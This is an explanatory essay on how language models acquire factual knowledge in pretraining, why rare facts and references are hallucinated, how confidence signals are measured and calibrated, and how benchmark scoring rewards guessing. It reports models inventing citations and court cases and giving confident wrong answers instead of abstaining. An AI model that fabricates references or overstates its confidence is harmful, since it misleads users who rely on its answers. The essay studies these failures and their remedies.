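To see how each mention of a fact affects a model, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, added invented facts to the pretraining of OLMo, an earlier model in the same open series as OLMo 2. GPT-4 wrote 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. The researchers then resumed training from saved copies of OLMo, with the passages mixed into the ordinary text. Forty passages appeared once, 40 appeared ten times in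 the same words, and 40 appeared ten times in different words, with 100 training steps between appearances. (A step is one update of the parameters, here after about 4 million tokens.) After each step, they measured the probability the model gave to the correct endings of test sentences. Some of these sentences copied the passage, some reworded it, and some required combining several of its statements.

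The probability rose soon after each reading and then fell, and the first reading produced the largest rise. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each reading than the 1-billion-parameter model, but later copies of a model, which had already read more text, gained no more than earlier copies. In the larger model, after ten identical readings, the share of the gain that remained fell by about 25 percentage points with each tenfold increase in later training steps. The fitted line for reworded sentences puts that share at about 60% after 100 steps and 35% after 1,000.

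Chang and colleagues measured gains on a logarithmic scale, so each gain multiplies a probability. If, for example, each mention of a stranger's birthday doubles the odds of the right date, even after some forgetting, the probability rises from 1 in 365 to about 0.5% after one mention, 8% after five and 58% after nine. After one mention, a slight bias toward another date, such as 1 January, can still outweigh the gain.

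If mentions of a fact are too far apart, a model may lose what it gained from one before it reaches the next. Chang and colleagues call the longest interval at which a model can still learn a fact its "learnability threshold". Extending their fitted lines suggests that the larger model would lose its gains on reworded sentences after roughly 70 to 300 billion tokens. In a training run of 3 trillion tokens, a fact would then need about 10 to 40 evenly spaced mentions. These figures are rough because the researchers tracked the effect of each passage for less than 10 billion tokens after its last reading and didn't test whether the model could give the facts as answers. The threshold also depends on how developers train the model. When each training step used a sixteenth as much text, the estimated threshold was dozens of times shorter.

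### Why varied wording helps

Reading the same passage ten times raised the probabilities more than reading ten reworded versions, but the larger model generally forgot the repeated passages faster. By the end of the experiment, the gains from both methods were similar. The smaller model's results were mixed, and at one stage of training it forgot the reworded passages faster.

The effect is much larger when models are tested with questions. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on synthetic biographies that gave each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. They then fine-tuned the models, training them further on a smaller set of questions about half of the people, and tested them on the same questions about the other half. With varied biographies, the models could answer questions about most of what they had memorised. But in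 the pair's earlier work, when each person had only one biography, repeated in the same words, models memorised the text and could answer almost none of the questions. Such a model might complete "Anya Briar Forger was born on" correctly and still fail when asked for Anya's birthday.

Forty articles that journalists wrote in their own words should therefore teach a model more than forty copies of one obituary, although both contain forty mentions of the birthday. Upweighting a document by repeating it exactly has the same limitation.

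### How much a model can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li measured knowledge in bits. A birthday without the year takes about 8.5 bits, because log₂ 365 is about 8.5, and one of their biographies takes about 48, not counting the name. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter. At 100 appearances, they stored about 1. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore hold nearly four million of these biographies at 1,000 appearances and about half as many at 100. The 1,000 appearances can all occur in a single pass over the data, since web text may state the capital of the United States a million times.

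The rest of the training text also matters. In a further experiment, only an eighth of the text described the people of interest, and the remainder was filler biographies from a second population.

| Filler | Appearances of each useful fact | Useful knowledge stored, relative to 100 appearances without filler |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, repeated constantly | 100 | The same |
| 100 million people | 100 | As little as 1/20 |
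| 100 million people | 300 | About 1/3 |
| 100 million people | 600 | About 2/3 |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | About 3/4 |
| 100 million people, with a special marker before each useful text | 100 | About 1/2 |

In a typical run with the larger filler population, each filler person appeared only 0.2 times on average. The model learned almost nothing about these people, but their presence made it much worse at learning facts that appeared 100 times. A long tail of one-off facts can therefore cause errors about better-documented facts, and the singleton rate doesn't measure those errors. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the marker to putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph. The model learned without instruction to prioritize marked text.

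### The same count can give different results

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used similar biographies to study when learning happens. Their main model was small, with 44 million parameters, and they tested it on sentences about each person that were not in its training data.

The model first learned how common each city or employer was in the population. Its performance then plateaued for a long time before it began to learn about individuals. During this plateau, it developed patterns of attention (the mechanism that relates each word to earlier ones) that connect a name with the details that follow. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a fully trained one, the plateau disappeared. Before these patterns exist, the model learns very little about a person from each mention.

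In one run with 128,000 people, 8,000 "celebrities" appeared eight times as often as everyone else. The celebrities averaged about 89 biographies each, and the model confidently got their details right. The other people averaged about 11 each, and the model got around half of their details right. In another run with the same length and number of people, the model trained on a smaller group first and then on everyone. It got 95% of all details right, with an average of 16 biographies per person. Repeating the smaller group early shortened the plateau, which left more of the training for learning about the rest.

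The number of repetitions a model needs to learn a fact varies. Eleven were enough for one small model to learn about half of the details, but a large model trained on web text could need more or fewer.

### Frequency and accuracy in real models

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues looked for the same relationship in ordinary training text in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). For each quiz question, they counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly with around 10 such documents and more than 55% with 10,000. In a sample the researchers read, only a third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, so ten documents may include only three or four that state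 the fact.

Human readers with access to the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to certain questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those with few, because the first model had already done badly on them. This is good evidence that the documents themselves cause much of the difference in accuracy.

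Mallen, Asai and colleagues tested less famous subjects in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022). Their PopQA test has about 14,000 questions, and they used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often people discuss each subject. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and a version of GPT-3 scored 19%. Larger models improved mainly on popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues found that size helped with rare facts too, although their trend line implied that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people who could read the relevant text. The two results are compatible if larger models need fewer mentions to learn a fact but still need well more than one, since many of PopQA's subjects are probably rarer than anything in an ordinary quiz.

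Estimates like 10¹⁸ assume that developers change only model size, but they have also improved training data and methods. Yona and colleagues argue that models have improved on factual questions mostly by storing more facts, but they report that frontier models without search or other tools still make errors on simple questions about very rare subjects, such as which American television station first showed a particular Canadian reality series.

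Outsiders can seldom count how often a fact appears in a model's training data. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tests 32 models on 1,094 questions about obscure knowledge, therefore estimates frequency from a public text collection, which may differ from the data any of the models were trained on. Open training data avoids this problem. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, the link between frequency and accuracy appears after about 30,000 training steps and grows stronger as training continues. It holds across 12 languages, but the model also gets many facts right even when they are rare in a given language, mainly because it has learned them in another. A count in one language can therefore understate how often a fact appeared in training.

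Ye and colleagues come closest to testing facts that appear only once in training. They wrote multiple-choice questions about subjects whose names occur exactly once in OLMo 2's training text, and they report that the model chose the right answer in only 54% of cases, though larger versions did better. On questions about events after the model's release, accuracy was between 33% and 44%. The difference suggests that a model retains some information from a single mention. However, the comparison exaggerates this difference, because the researchers had removed any later event that a model could describe correctly without seeing the options. Choosing from a list is also much easier than producing a date from memory.

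### Teaching a model new facts after pretraining

Fine-tuning a model to add missing facts can damage what it already knows. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on mixtures of questions it could already answer and questions it couldn't. It learned the new answers more slowly than the familiar ones. The new facts did little harm early on, when the model had learned few of them, but as it learned more, it made more mistakes on other questions, including ones it could previously answer. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage. The mistakes may have increased because such examples train a model to answer whether or not it has the fact in memory.

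Zucchet and colleagues found faster damage when they fine-tuned their model only on people it had never encountered. Its accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns stayed stable, so the researchers think the new facts overwrote old ones in the layers that store associations. Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced the forgetting but didn't prevent the initial drop in accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues may have seen slower damage because their training sets also included familiar facts.

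Fine-tuning on the 120,000 people who weren't celebrities, who were rare in pretraining but not new, raised accuracy from about 50% to nearly 70% without the rapid drop seen with new people. An earlier mention can therefore help even if the model can't yet recall the fact, because it makes later fine-tuning less disruptive.

### Fabricated references

Language models are known for citing books, articles and court cases that don't exist. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research containing invented cases. Yet the singleton argument predicts few such errors, because most publications appear more than once in the training data.

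A paper mentioned twice no longer counts towards the singleton rate, but a model typically needs far more than two mentions to learn it. The general theorem by Kalai and colleagues, which compares writing valid text with recognising it, covers this situation. Suppose 30% of the references in a source are to papers the model has seen but can't distinguish from invented ones, so it gives them no more probability than the invented ones. Half of the items in the theorem's test are valid, so the model wrongly rejects 15% of all items. Its minimum error rate when writing references is twice that, or 30%, apart from the theorem's small correction terms, even if none of the papers is a singleton.

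A model could fail to learn a reference because it lacks the space to store it. If a training collection mentions 100 million publications and each reference takes 200 bits, storing them all takes 20 billion bits, which would fill 10 billion parameters at Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of 2 bits per parameter. Large models have more parameters than this, but Kalai and Vempala point out that they must also encode many other types of information. Reaching 2 bits per parameter also requires each fact to appear about 1,000 times in training, and few papers appear that often. For most papers, too little repetition is therefore probably a bigger problem than too little space.

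The form of references may make things worse, because a paper's title, authors and journal tend to appear in nearly the same words each time. Allen-Zhu and Li's models, trained on this sort of repetition, could complete a text but not answer questions about it. The separate parts of a reference are often common, so a model may know a field's leading authors, its journals and the usual style of its titles, and combine them into a paper that nobody wrote, much as the bigram model combined details from different films.

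Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinate or Memorize?*, tested whether a model cites better-known papers more accurately. Niimi had GPT-4.1 produce 100 computer science references and compared them with real records. Accuracy rose with the number of citations, and above about 1,000 citations the model reproduced the details almost word for word, though it sometimes confused highly cited papers on similar subjects. This figure may match Allen-Zhu and Li's 1,000 appearances by coincidence, because citation counts are only a rough guide to how often the training text mentions a paper. A paper with 1,000 citations may also appear on thousands of other web pages, and many of the articles that cite it may be behind paywalls.

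### What the number of mentions implies about confidence

If someone knew only that a question had about ten relevant documents in BLOOM's training text, 25% would be a reasonable confidence in BLOOM's answer. Over many such questions, this would be well calibrated, but like Model C's constant 60%, it wouldn't help anyone tell which answers were wrong.

Within one kind of question, a subject's popularity only loosely predicts whether a model answers correctly. In PopQA, the correlation between popularity and correctness was about 0.4 for GPT-3 and 0.1 for one of the smallest models. The correlation is weak partly because models can guess some answers. Mallen and colleagues note that a model can often infer someone's country from their name, so it may be right about a person it has hardly read about. For occupations, authors and film directors, which are harder to guess, popularity tended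 to matter more for the larger models.

Two singletons can also leave very different traces in a model's parameters. One may have appeared shortly before training ended and the other a trillion tokens earlier, or one in a clearly marked reference work and the other among millions of unrelated names. The model's confidence could therefore distinguish them better than a count of mentions, which is the same for both. Zucchet and colleagues found some sign of this. Their model gave confident wrong answers about people who were not in its training data, but on average it was less confident about them than about people who were.

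## What a model's confidence signals reveal about rare facts

Different measures of a model's confidence can give very different results for the same question. Suppose a user asks a model for the birthday of Mara Ellison, an invented private individual, and samples ten answers. Four are 12 March, two are 3 May, and the remaining four are each a different date.

### Six signals for one birthday

The most direct signal is the probability of the answer's words. If the model writes "March" with probability 0.5 and then "12" with probability 0.8, the answer "March 12" has a probability of 0.4. *Popular but Wrong*, by Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), instead averages the token probabilities, which gives 0.65 here. One of the measures in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, by Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), is the probability of the first token alone. That would be 0.5 here, but this is the combined probability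 of every date in March.

These measures all depend on wording. If the model might also write "12 March" or "She was born on March 12", the date's total probability is split among the versions, so each version has a lower probability than the date itself.

A model's confidence also depends on how the question is worded. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) had models choose among fixed answers to factual statements and found that most models were overconfident when tested with a single phrasing. Averaging confidence over five phrasings worked best, counting any phrasing that led to a different answer as zero. For example, if three phrasings give 12 March with 70% confidence each and the other two give different dates, the average is 42%. For Llama 3.1 8B, this method reduced the calibration error from 0.086 to 0.048. However, the test deliberately avoids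 very rare facts.

Four of the ten repeated samples give 12 March, so agreement on that date is 40%. The samples have to follow the model's own probabilities, because a model that always picks the most likely word would give the same date every time. With only ten samples, the standard error is about 15 percentage points.

Agreement takes account only of the most common date. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, also reflects how the other answers are spread. They sample ten answers and use another language model to group those with the same meaning, which they define as each implying the other. The entropy is

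SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the total probability of all answers with meaning c. If the word probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples with that meaning can replace it. For Mara Ellison, this gives −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 ln 0.1), or 1.61, the same as for five equally likely dates. Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different dates would give 2.30.

The result depends on how the method groups the answers. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model sometimes dated the launch of a television service to "1998" and sometimes to "1 October 1998". The method counted these as different meanings, so a correct answer looked uncertain.

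A model can also judge its own answer, an approach that Saurav Kadavath and colleagues proposed in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). In the version that Farquhar and colleagues tested, the prompt contains several sampled answers, the model's most likely answer, and a question about whether that most likely answer is true or false. The confidence is the probability the model gives to "true". The prompt can also include up to 20 other questions, each with a proposed answer marked right or wrong.

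Asking the model for a percentage is simpler, but the results are often poor. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral 7B for people's birth years. Its stated percentages had a Brier score of 1.50 on Brier's original scale of 0 to 2, compared with 0.11 for a measure based on agreement. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) analysed 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions. Models mostly gave the same few high percentages. In instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow instructions), these percentages showed no correlation with accuracy, while some reasoning models did slightly better. A "90%" beside 12 March would therefore mean little without a record of how often that model is right when it gives that number.

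Finally, a developer can train a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether the model's answer is correct. The developer trains it on activity recorded while the model answers questions with known answers. The probe could then flag the question about Mara Ellison without repeated sampling. But the probe that Farquhar and colleagues tested did worse on questions from datasets it wasn't trained on. A probe for rare facts may therefore need training on rare facts, whose answers are the hardest to verify.

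Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for the model's own judgement and 0.69 for the probe. Entropy computed over exact wordings, ignoring meaning, also scored 0.69. The tasks covered trivia, biology, arithmetic and general knowledge. In a smaller test, Farquhar and colleagues checked 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They turned each claim into questions and sampled three new answers to each question. Semantic entropy again identified false claims better than the model's own judgement.

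### Why agreement can match accuracy

Pretraining doesn't explicitly teach a model to estimate its own accuracy, yet the share of a base model's sampled answers that agree often matches how often it is right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple, offers an explanation. They sample 50 answers to each question and group them by meaning. The most common meaning counts as the model's answer, and its share of the samples counts as the model's confidence.

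Suppose that, on many birthday questions, a model gives its favourite date a probability of 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of that date to 0.6, and raising the others in proportion, would reduce the average prediction loss by

0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023

Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment, based only on its confidence, would lower its loss.

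The rest of the explanation is a conjecture, though they prove weaker versions of some steps. It holds that pretraining will find such an adjustment if it is easy to learn. Because a model writes one word at a time, making 12 March less likely means changing the probability of every opening that could lead to that date. This is easy only if the model can predict, before its first word, how its own answers will be distributed. For an unfamiliar name, it needs to predict only that the dates it gives will vary widely, not which date is right.

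The researchers ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and size made little difference. The researchers also trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's own answers to mathematics questions. Where the distribution was easier to predict, the model tended to be better calibrated, in line with the theory.

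The theory applies only to questions like those in the training text. It also requires that no easy adjustment to the model would lower its loss on the questions being tested, and a model can perform well on average across the training text without meeting this requirement. A base model could therefore be calibrated on a broad quiz but not on the quiz's questions about private individuals. One of the factual sets, SimpleQA, consists of questions chosen to be hard, but the experiments didn't separate facts by how often they occurred in training.

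### How post-training and reasoning disturb calibration

OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4 were early evidence that post-training can damage calibration on multiple-choice questions. Müller and colleagues extended this comparison to models from five providers and examined how the probabilities of the answer letters changed. Many instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all their probability on one letter, whatever the question. Among reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral did the same, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, whose written reasoning covers several options, spread their probability more widely.

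Nakkiran and colleagues' theory may explain why calibration depends on the type of post-training. Fine-tuning on example answers uses the same loss as pretraining, so their argument still applies, but it doesn't apply to training that rewards preferred answers. They compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and one fine-tuned on examples were better calibrated than one that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

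Written reasoning can worsen a model's calibration because the model often can't predict the result of a long calculation before starting it. Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples.

Müller and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about agreement among final answers, which was the only one of their four methods to remain well calibrated over long reasoning. Their study design may partly explain the difference. They had models judge each multiple-choice option separately, and one of their main comparisons uses the correlation between confidence and accuracy. A high correlation doesn't guarantee calibration. If answers with 30%, 50% and 70% agreement are right 60%, 80% and 100% of the time, the correlation is perfect, but the model is 30 points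 underconfident at each level.

### Calibrated but hard to use

Even a well-calibrated signal may do little to separate right dates from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues reviewed published AUROC values for realistic factual questions and found them clustered between 0.70 and 0.85. For biographies written by GPT-4o-mini, a task they consider close to a test of rare facts, the range was 0.68 to 0.72.

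The researchers simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. Abstaining on the least confident answers until the error rate fell to 5% discarded 52% of the correct answers, leaving only 36 of the original 75 per 100 answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the loss of correct answers would be about 28%. This loss falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches about 0.95, well above the reported values.

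Yona and colleagues conjecture that this gap may be inherent because models may lack the information to separate truths from errors perfectly. The published values show that the signals tested so far fall short, but they don't rule out a better one. For arbitrary facts, a signal would only need to detect whether the model had learned a date, not identify the right one, as with the abstaining model that answers only about people in its training data.

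Better calibration may not solve this problem. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence scores on true and false statements in eight languages. The paper's own method compares how likely a model is to write a statement after a prompt describing true statements and after one describing false statements. If the statement is twice as likely after the first prompt, the confidence score is 2/3, assuming true and false statements are equally common and ignoring an adjustment for length.

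| Confidence score | Calibration error, English | AUROC, English | Calibration error, Hindi | AUROC, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Probability of "true" relative to "false" | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Comparison of the two prompts | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.58 |

The comparison method looks much better calibrated in Hindi than in English, but in Hindi it is much worse at separating true statements from false ones. Its Brier score in Hindi is 0.248, barely better than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 50% would get.

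### Errors that come with high confidence

Some wrong answers have high enough confidence to pass a reasonable threshold. Simhi and colleagues selected trivia questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then put the same questions in a different setting, such as a message from a child working on a school project. The model now sometimes answered wrongly, and between 10% and 40% of these errors had confidence above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. In a similar test, *HACK* (2025) found 9% to 43%.

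When Simhi and colleagues compared two settings for a Llama model, the sets of confident errors overlapped by 27%, compared with about 4% for randomly chosen errors, so the confident errors weren't simply noise. They studied only questions that the model could otherwise answer. Their results therefore show that a model can be confidently wrong even about facts it has learned, but not how often this happens with singletons.

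*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examines errors that a model repeats in every sample. Larger models make fewer errors that vary from sample to sample, but their repeated errors stay as common or become more common. The paper tested four types of detection method, and all of them performed poorly on repeated errors. Adding evidence from a second model's internal activity improved detection, because different models often repeat different errors.

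Suppose the only obituary of Mara Ellison misprints her birthday as 12 March, and a model has memorised that date. All ten sampled answers would then give the same wrong date, so their semantic entropy would be zero. Checking against a second model would reveal the error only if that model hadn't learned the same misprint.

A model can also confidently give a well-known name instead of the right one. Ni and colleagues asked models about film directors, singers and the birthplaces of basketball players. In roughly 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's errors, its answer was more popular than the right one, such as a better-known director. Its wrong answers about birthplaces were especially repetitive, and the number of different answers was only 13% of the number of errors. For films and songs, its confidence in a wrong answer tended to be higher if the answer and the subject often appeared in the same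 Wikipedia articles. Birthdays have few popular wrong answers apart from dates such as 1 January, so this kind of error may be less common for them than for birthplaces.

### Overconfidence hidden by the average

In an earlier example, a model that gave every answer 80% confidence was calibrated overall, but 49 of its 50 answers about well-documented facts were right, compared with only 31 of 50 about obscure ones.

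The Brier score alone doesn't show this, because it would also be 0.16 if each group had been right 80% of the time. Chen and colleagues divide such scores into calibration loss, grouping loss and an irreducible remainder. The grouping loss is the average squared gap between the accuracy of each group and the accuracy of all answers with the same confidence. Here each group's accuracy is 18 points from the overall accuracy, so the grouping loss is 0.18², or about 0.032. The other 0.128 comes from uncertainty within the groups.

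Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked Mistral 7B when each of about 5,000 people was born. Its confidence, based on agreement among repeated answers, was close to its accuracy overall, but less so for people with few links to their Wikipedia pages. Calibration differed more by nationality. It was satisfactory for American and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Across several types of question, the models tended to be more overconfident about less popular subjects.

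One remedy is to sort questions into eight groups, using a decision tree based on the model's internal activity, and adjust confidence to match accuracy separately in each group. On questions about who composed a piece of music, a single correction for all answers reduced Mistral 7B's Brier score from 0.242 to 0.203 but slightly increased the grouping loss. Separate corrections reduced the score to 0.190 and nearly eliminated the measured grouping loss. For birth years, the additional gain from separate corrections was negligible for Mistral 7B but substantial for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The method didn't help with open-ended questions.

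Ni and colleagues instead used popularity to adjust confidence. On average across six models and three sets of questions, this reduced confidence in wrong answers from 0.77 to 0.25 and expected calibration error from 0.36 to 0.05. Any correction based on known answers would probably have produced some of this improvement, because the models were so overconfident initially.

Even perfect group calibration cannot separate correct from incorrect answers within a group. In the same example, it would change the confidence to 98% for well-documented facts and 62% for obscure ones. This would raise the overall AUROC from 0.50 to 0.78, within the usual range in Yona and colleagues' review. But every answer in the obscure group would still have the same confidence, so the AUROC within that group would remain 0.50. A good AUROC on a mixed quiz may therefore largely reflect the difference between famous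 and obscure subjects.

Corrections for rare facts also need enough verified answers. With only 50 obscure facts and 62% accuracy, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. Both studies estimate popularity from Wikipedia or the related database Wikidata, so neither measures calibration on facts that occurred once in a model's training text.

### What a few samples can guarantee

Ten samples can greatly understate a model's uncertainty. If it guessed uniformly among 365 dates, its true semantic entropy would be ln 365, or 5.90, but ten samples can never give more than 2.30. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the usual estimate from ten samples was indeed too low on average. They correct it by estimating how many distinct meanings the model might produce:

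distinct meanings seen × samples / (samples − meanings seen once)

For Mara Ellison, this gives 6 × 10 / (10 − 4), or 10 possible dates. The formula works best if the model produces all its dates about equally often.

The estimate breaks down when every sample is different, because its denominator is then zero. By the arithmetic of the birthday problem, this would happen in 88% of cases if the model guessed uniformly among 365 dates. In those cases, McCabe and colleagues use a measure of how strongly the answers imply one another. Its result can't exceed the number of samples, so it could indicate that the model is guessing but wouldn't come close to 365. On biomedical questions, their correction still cut the average squared error of the entropy estimate by more than half, though it doesn't guarantee that an answer is true.

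*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) applies the Good–Turing estimate to a model's own answers. Four of the ten sampled dates occurred only once, so the estimated missing mass, which is the chance that another sample would be a new date, is 0.4. This equals the chance that the right date has not yet appeared only if the model produces each date as often as that date is right. A model that always gives the same wrong date would have an estimated missing mass of zero.

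They also estimate how much one more sample would reduce the missing mass. A new sample helps only if it produces an unseen answer, and it then removes that answer's probability p, so the expected reduction is the sum of p² over unseen answers. The answers seen exactly twice give an estimate of this sum:

expected reduction ≈ 2 × answers seen twice / samples²

Only 3 May occurred twice, so an eleventh sample should reduce the missing mass by about 2 × 1/100, or 0.02. Noorani and colleagues stop sampling when the expected reduction becomes small, which saves samples for questions where they are more useful.

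They combine these estimates with conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers that should contain the right one with a chosen probability. The set can include "everything else", meaning any answer the model hasn't produced. Each sampled answer scores 1 minus its estimated probability, while "everything else" scores 2 minus the missing mass, so it enters the set last. With 0.4 reserved for unseen dates, 12 March has a probability of 0.24 and scores 0.76, while 3 May has a probability of 0.12 and scores 0.88. Each of the four dates that occurred once scores 0.94, and "everything else" scores 1.6.

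To get 90% coverage, the tester takes many questions with verified answers and scores the right answer to each. The tester then sets the threshold so that about 90% of these scores are at or below it. With a threshold of 0.9, the set for Mara Ellison contains 12 March and 3 May, but with a threshold of 1.7 it also includes "everything else" and so rules out no date.

Such a set has at least a 90% chance of including the right answer, whether or not the model is calibrated. The guarantee assumes that the new question is exchangeable with the verified ones, as if they had all been drawn in random order from the same pool. The 90% is an average over questions. If nine in ten questions were about well-known people, sets could include the right date for 94% of well-known people and only 54% of obscure ones and still meet the target. Someone who asked only about obscure people would need a threshold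 based on verified questions about similar people.

On grade-school mathematics problems with 95% coverage, Noorani and colleagues' method included "everything else" in 16% of sets, compared with 61% and 70% for two earlier methods. Their other tests involved geometric shapes and reasoning about dates, so none measured recall of rare facts. The sets would be much less useful for strangers' birthdays. Ten random guesses include the right date at most 2.7% of the time, so 90% coverage would require "everything else" in at least 87% of sets.

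Conformal abstention gives one answer or none. Noorani and colleagues describe a version that estimates the risk of hallucination and abstains when the estimate exceeds a threshold set on verified questions. This limits the overall probability of hallucination, but again requires new questions to resemble the verified ones. A limit across all questions is also weaker than the same limit across only the questions the model answers. If at most 5% of all questions may receive a wrong answer and the model answers only 10% of them, half of its answers could be wrong within the limit.

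## Scoring and training that reward or punish guessing

A developer with a usable confidence signal still has to decide how confident a model must be to answer. That depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than "I don't know". Most tests of language models give both the same score. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is a main reason why finished chatbots still guess. Their theorem about pretraining explains only why base models guess.

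### When a guess pays

Under right-or-wrong scoring, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing beats abstaining on average whenever p is above zero. A program that guessed the birthdays of 3,650 strangers would gain about ten points by luck and lose none for its roughly 3,640 wrong answers.

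*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves that when a model is scored on accuracy, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model's beliefs. If a question has finitely many possible answers and one of them is right, at least one must have some chance of being right, so guessing that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. The proof also covers models that can search the web, because a guess still has a higher expected score when a search finds nothing.

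Now suppose a wrong answer loses L points. The expected score for answering is p − L(1−p), which is above zero only if

p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. The 2025 preprint pairs 75% with a penalty of 2, but this is a misprint, because its own formula, t/(1−t), gives 0.75/0.25, or 3. On a multiple-choice test with five options, losing a quarter of a point for each error gives a threshold of 20%, so a blind guess gains nothing on average.

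A tester can get the same effect by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" t, then subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1−t gives 1, −L and 0, where L = t/(1−t). With 75% credit for abstaining, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

The three models from the earlier calibration example show what such a penalty measures. All three get the same six of ten answers right, but Model B is overconfident and Model C gives every answer 60% confidence. If each answers only when its confidence exceeds the threshold, the average scores per question are:

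| Penalty for an error | Threshold | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

All three models have the same plain accuracy. With a penalty of 2, Model A gives only its five better answers, while Model C can't tell which of its answers are good and abstains on all ten questions. Model B answers every question because it puts 70% confidence on answers that are right only 40% of the time. A calibrated model that follows the rule never has an expected score below zero, because it can always abstain. A clearly negative score over many questions is therefore a sign of overconfidence.

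### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields). Nine use right-or-wrong grading and give no credit for abstaining. SWE-bench, for example, gives a faulty repair the same score as an admission of uncertainty.

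The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, abstaining may score lower than giving an answer with errors. The grading guide assigns 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, which could describe "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding more hallucination tests won't be enough. One dedicated test can fix a chatbot's habit of opening replies with "Certainly", they argue, because dropping the word hardly affects scores on other tests. But a model that stops guessing loses points on almost every major benchmark, and one good result on a hallucination test may not make up for that. They therefore want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks themselves.

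The review is good evidence about what tests reward but weaker evidence about why models guess, because the researchers didn't train or select models under different scoring rules and compare the results. Developers also sometimes accept lower accuracy. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini declines most questions on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and gets fewer right than the older o4-mini, which answers nearly all.

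| SimpleQA | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt: right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary prompt: wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Ordinary prompt: no answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Prompt that asks for a best guess: right | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Prompt that asks for a best guess: wrong | 76.7% | 79.3% |
| Prompt that asks for a best guess: no answer | 1.5% | 0.4% |

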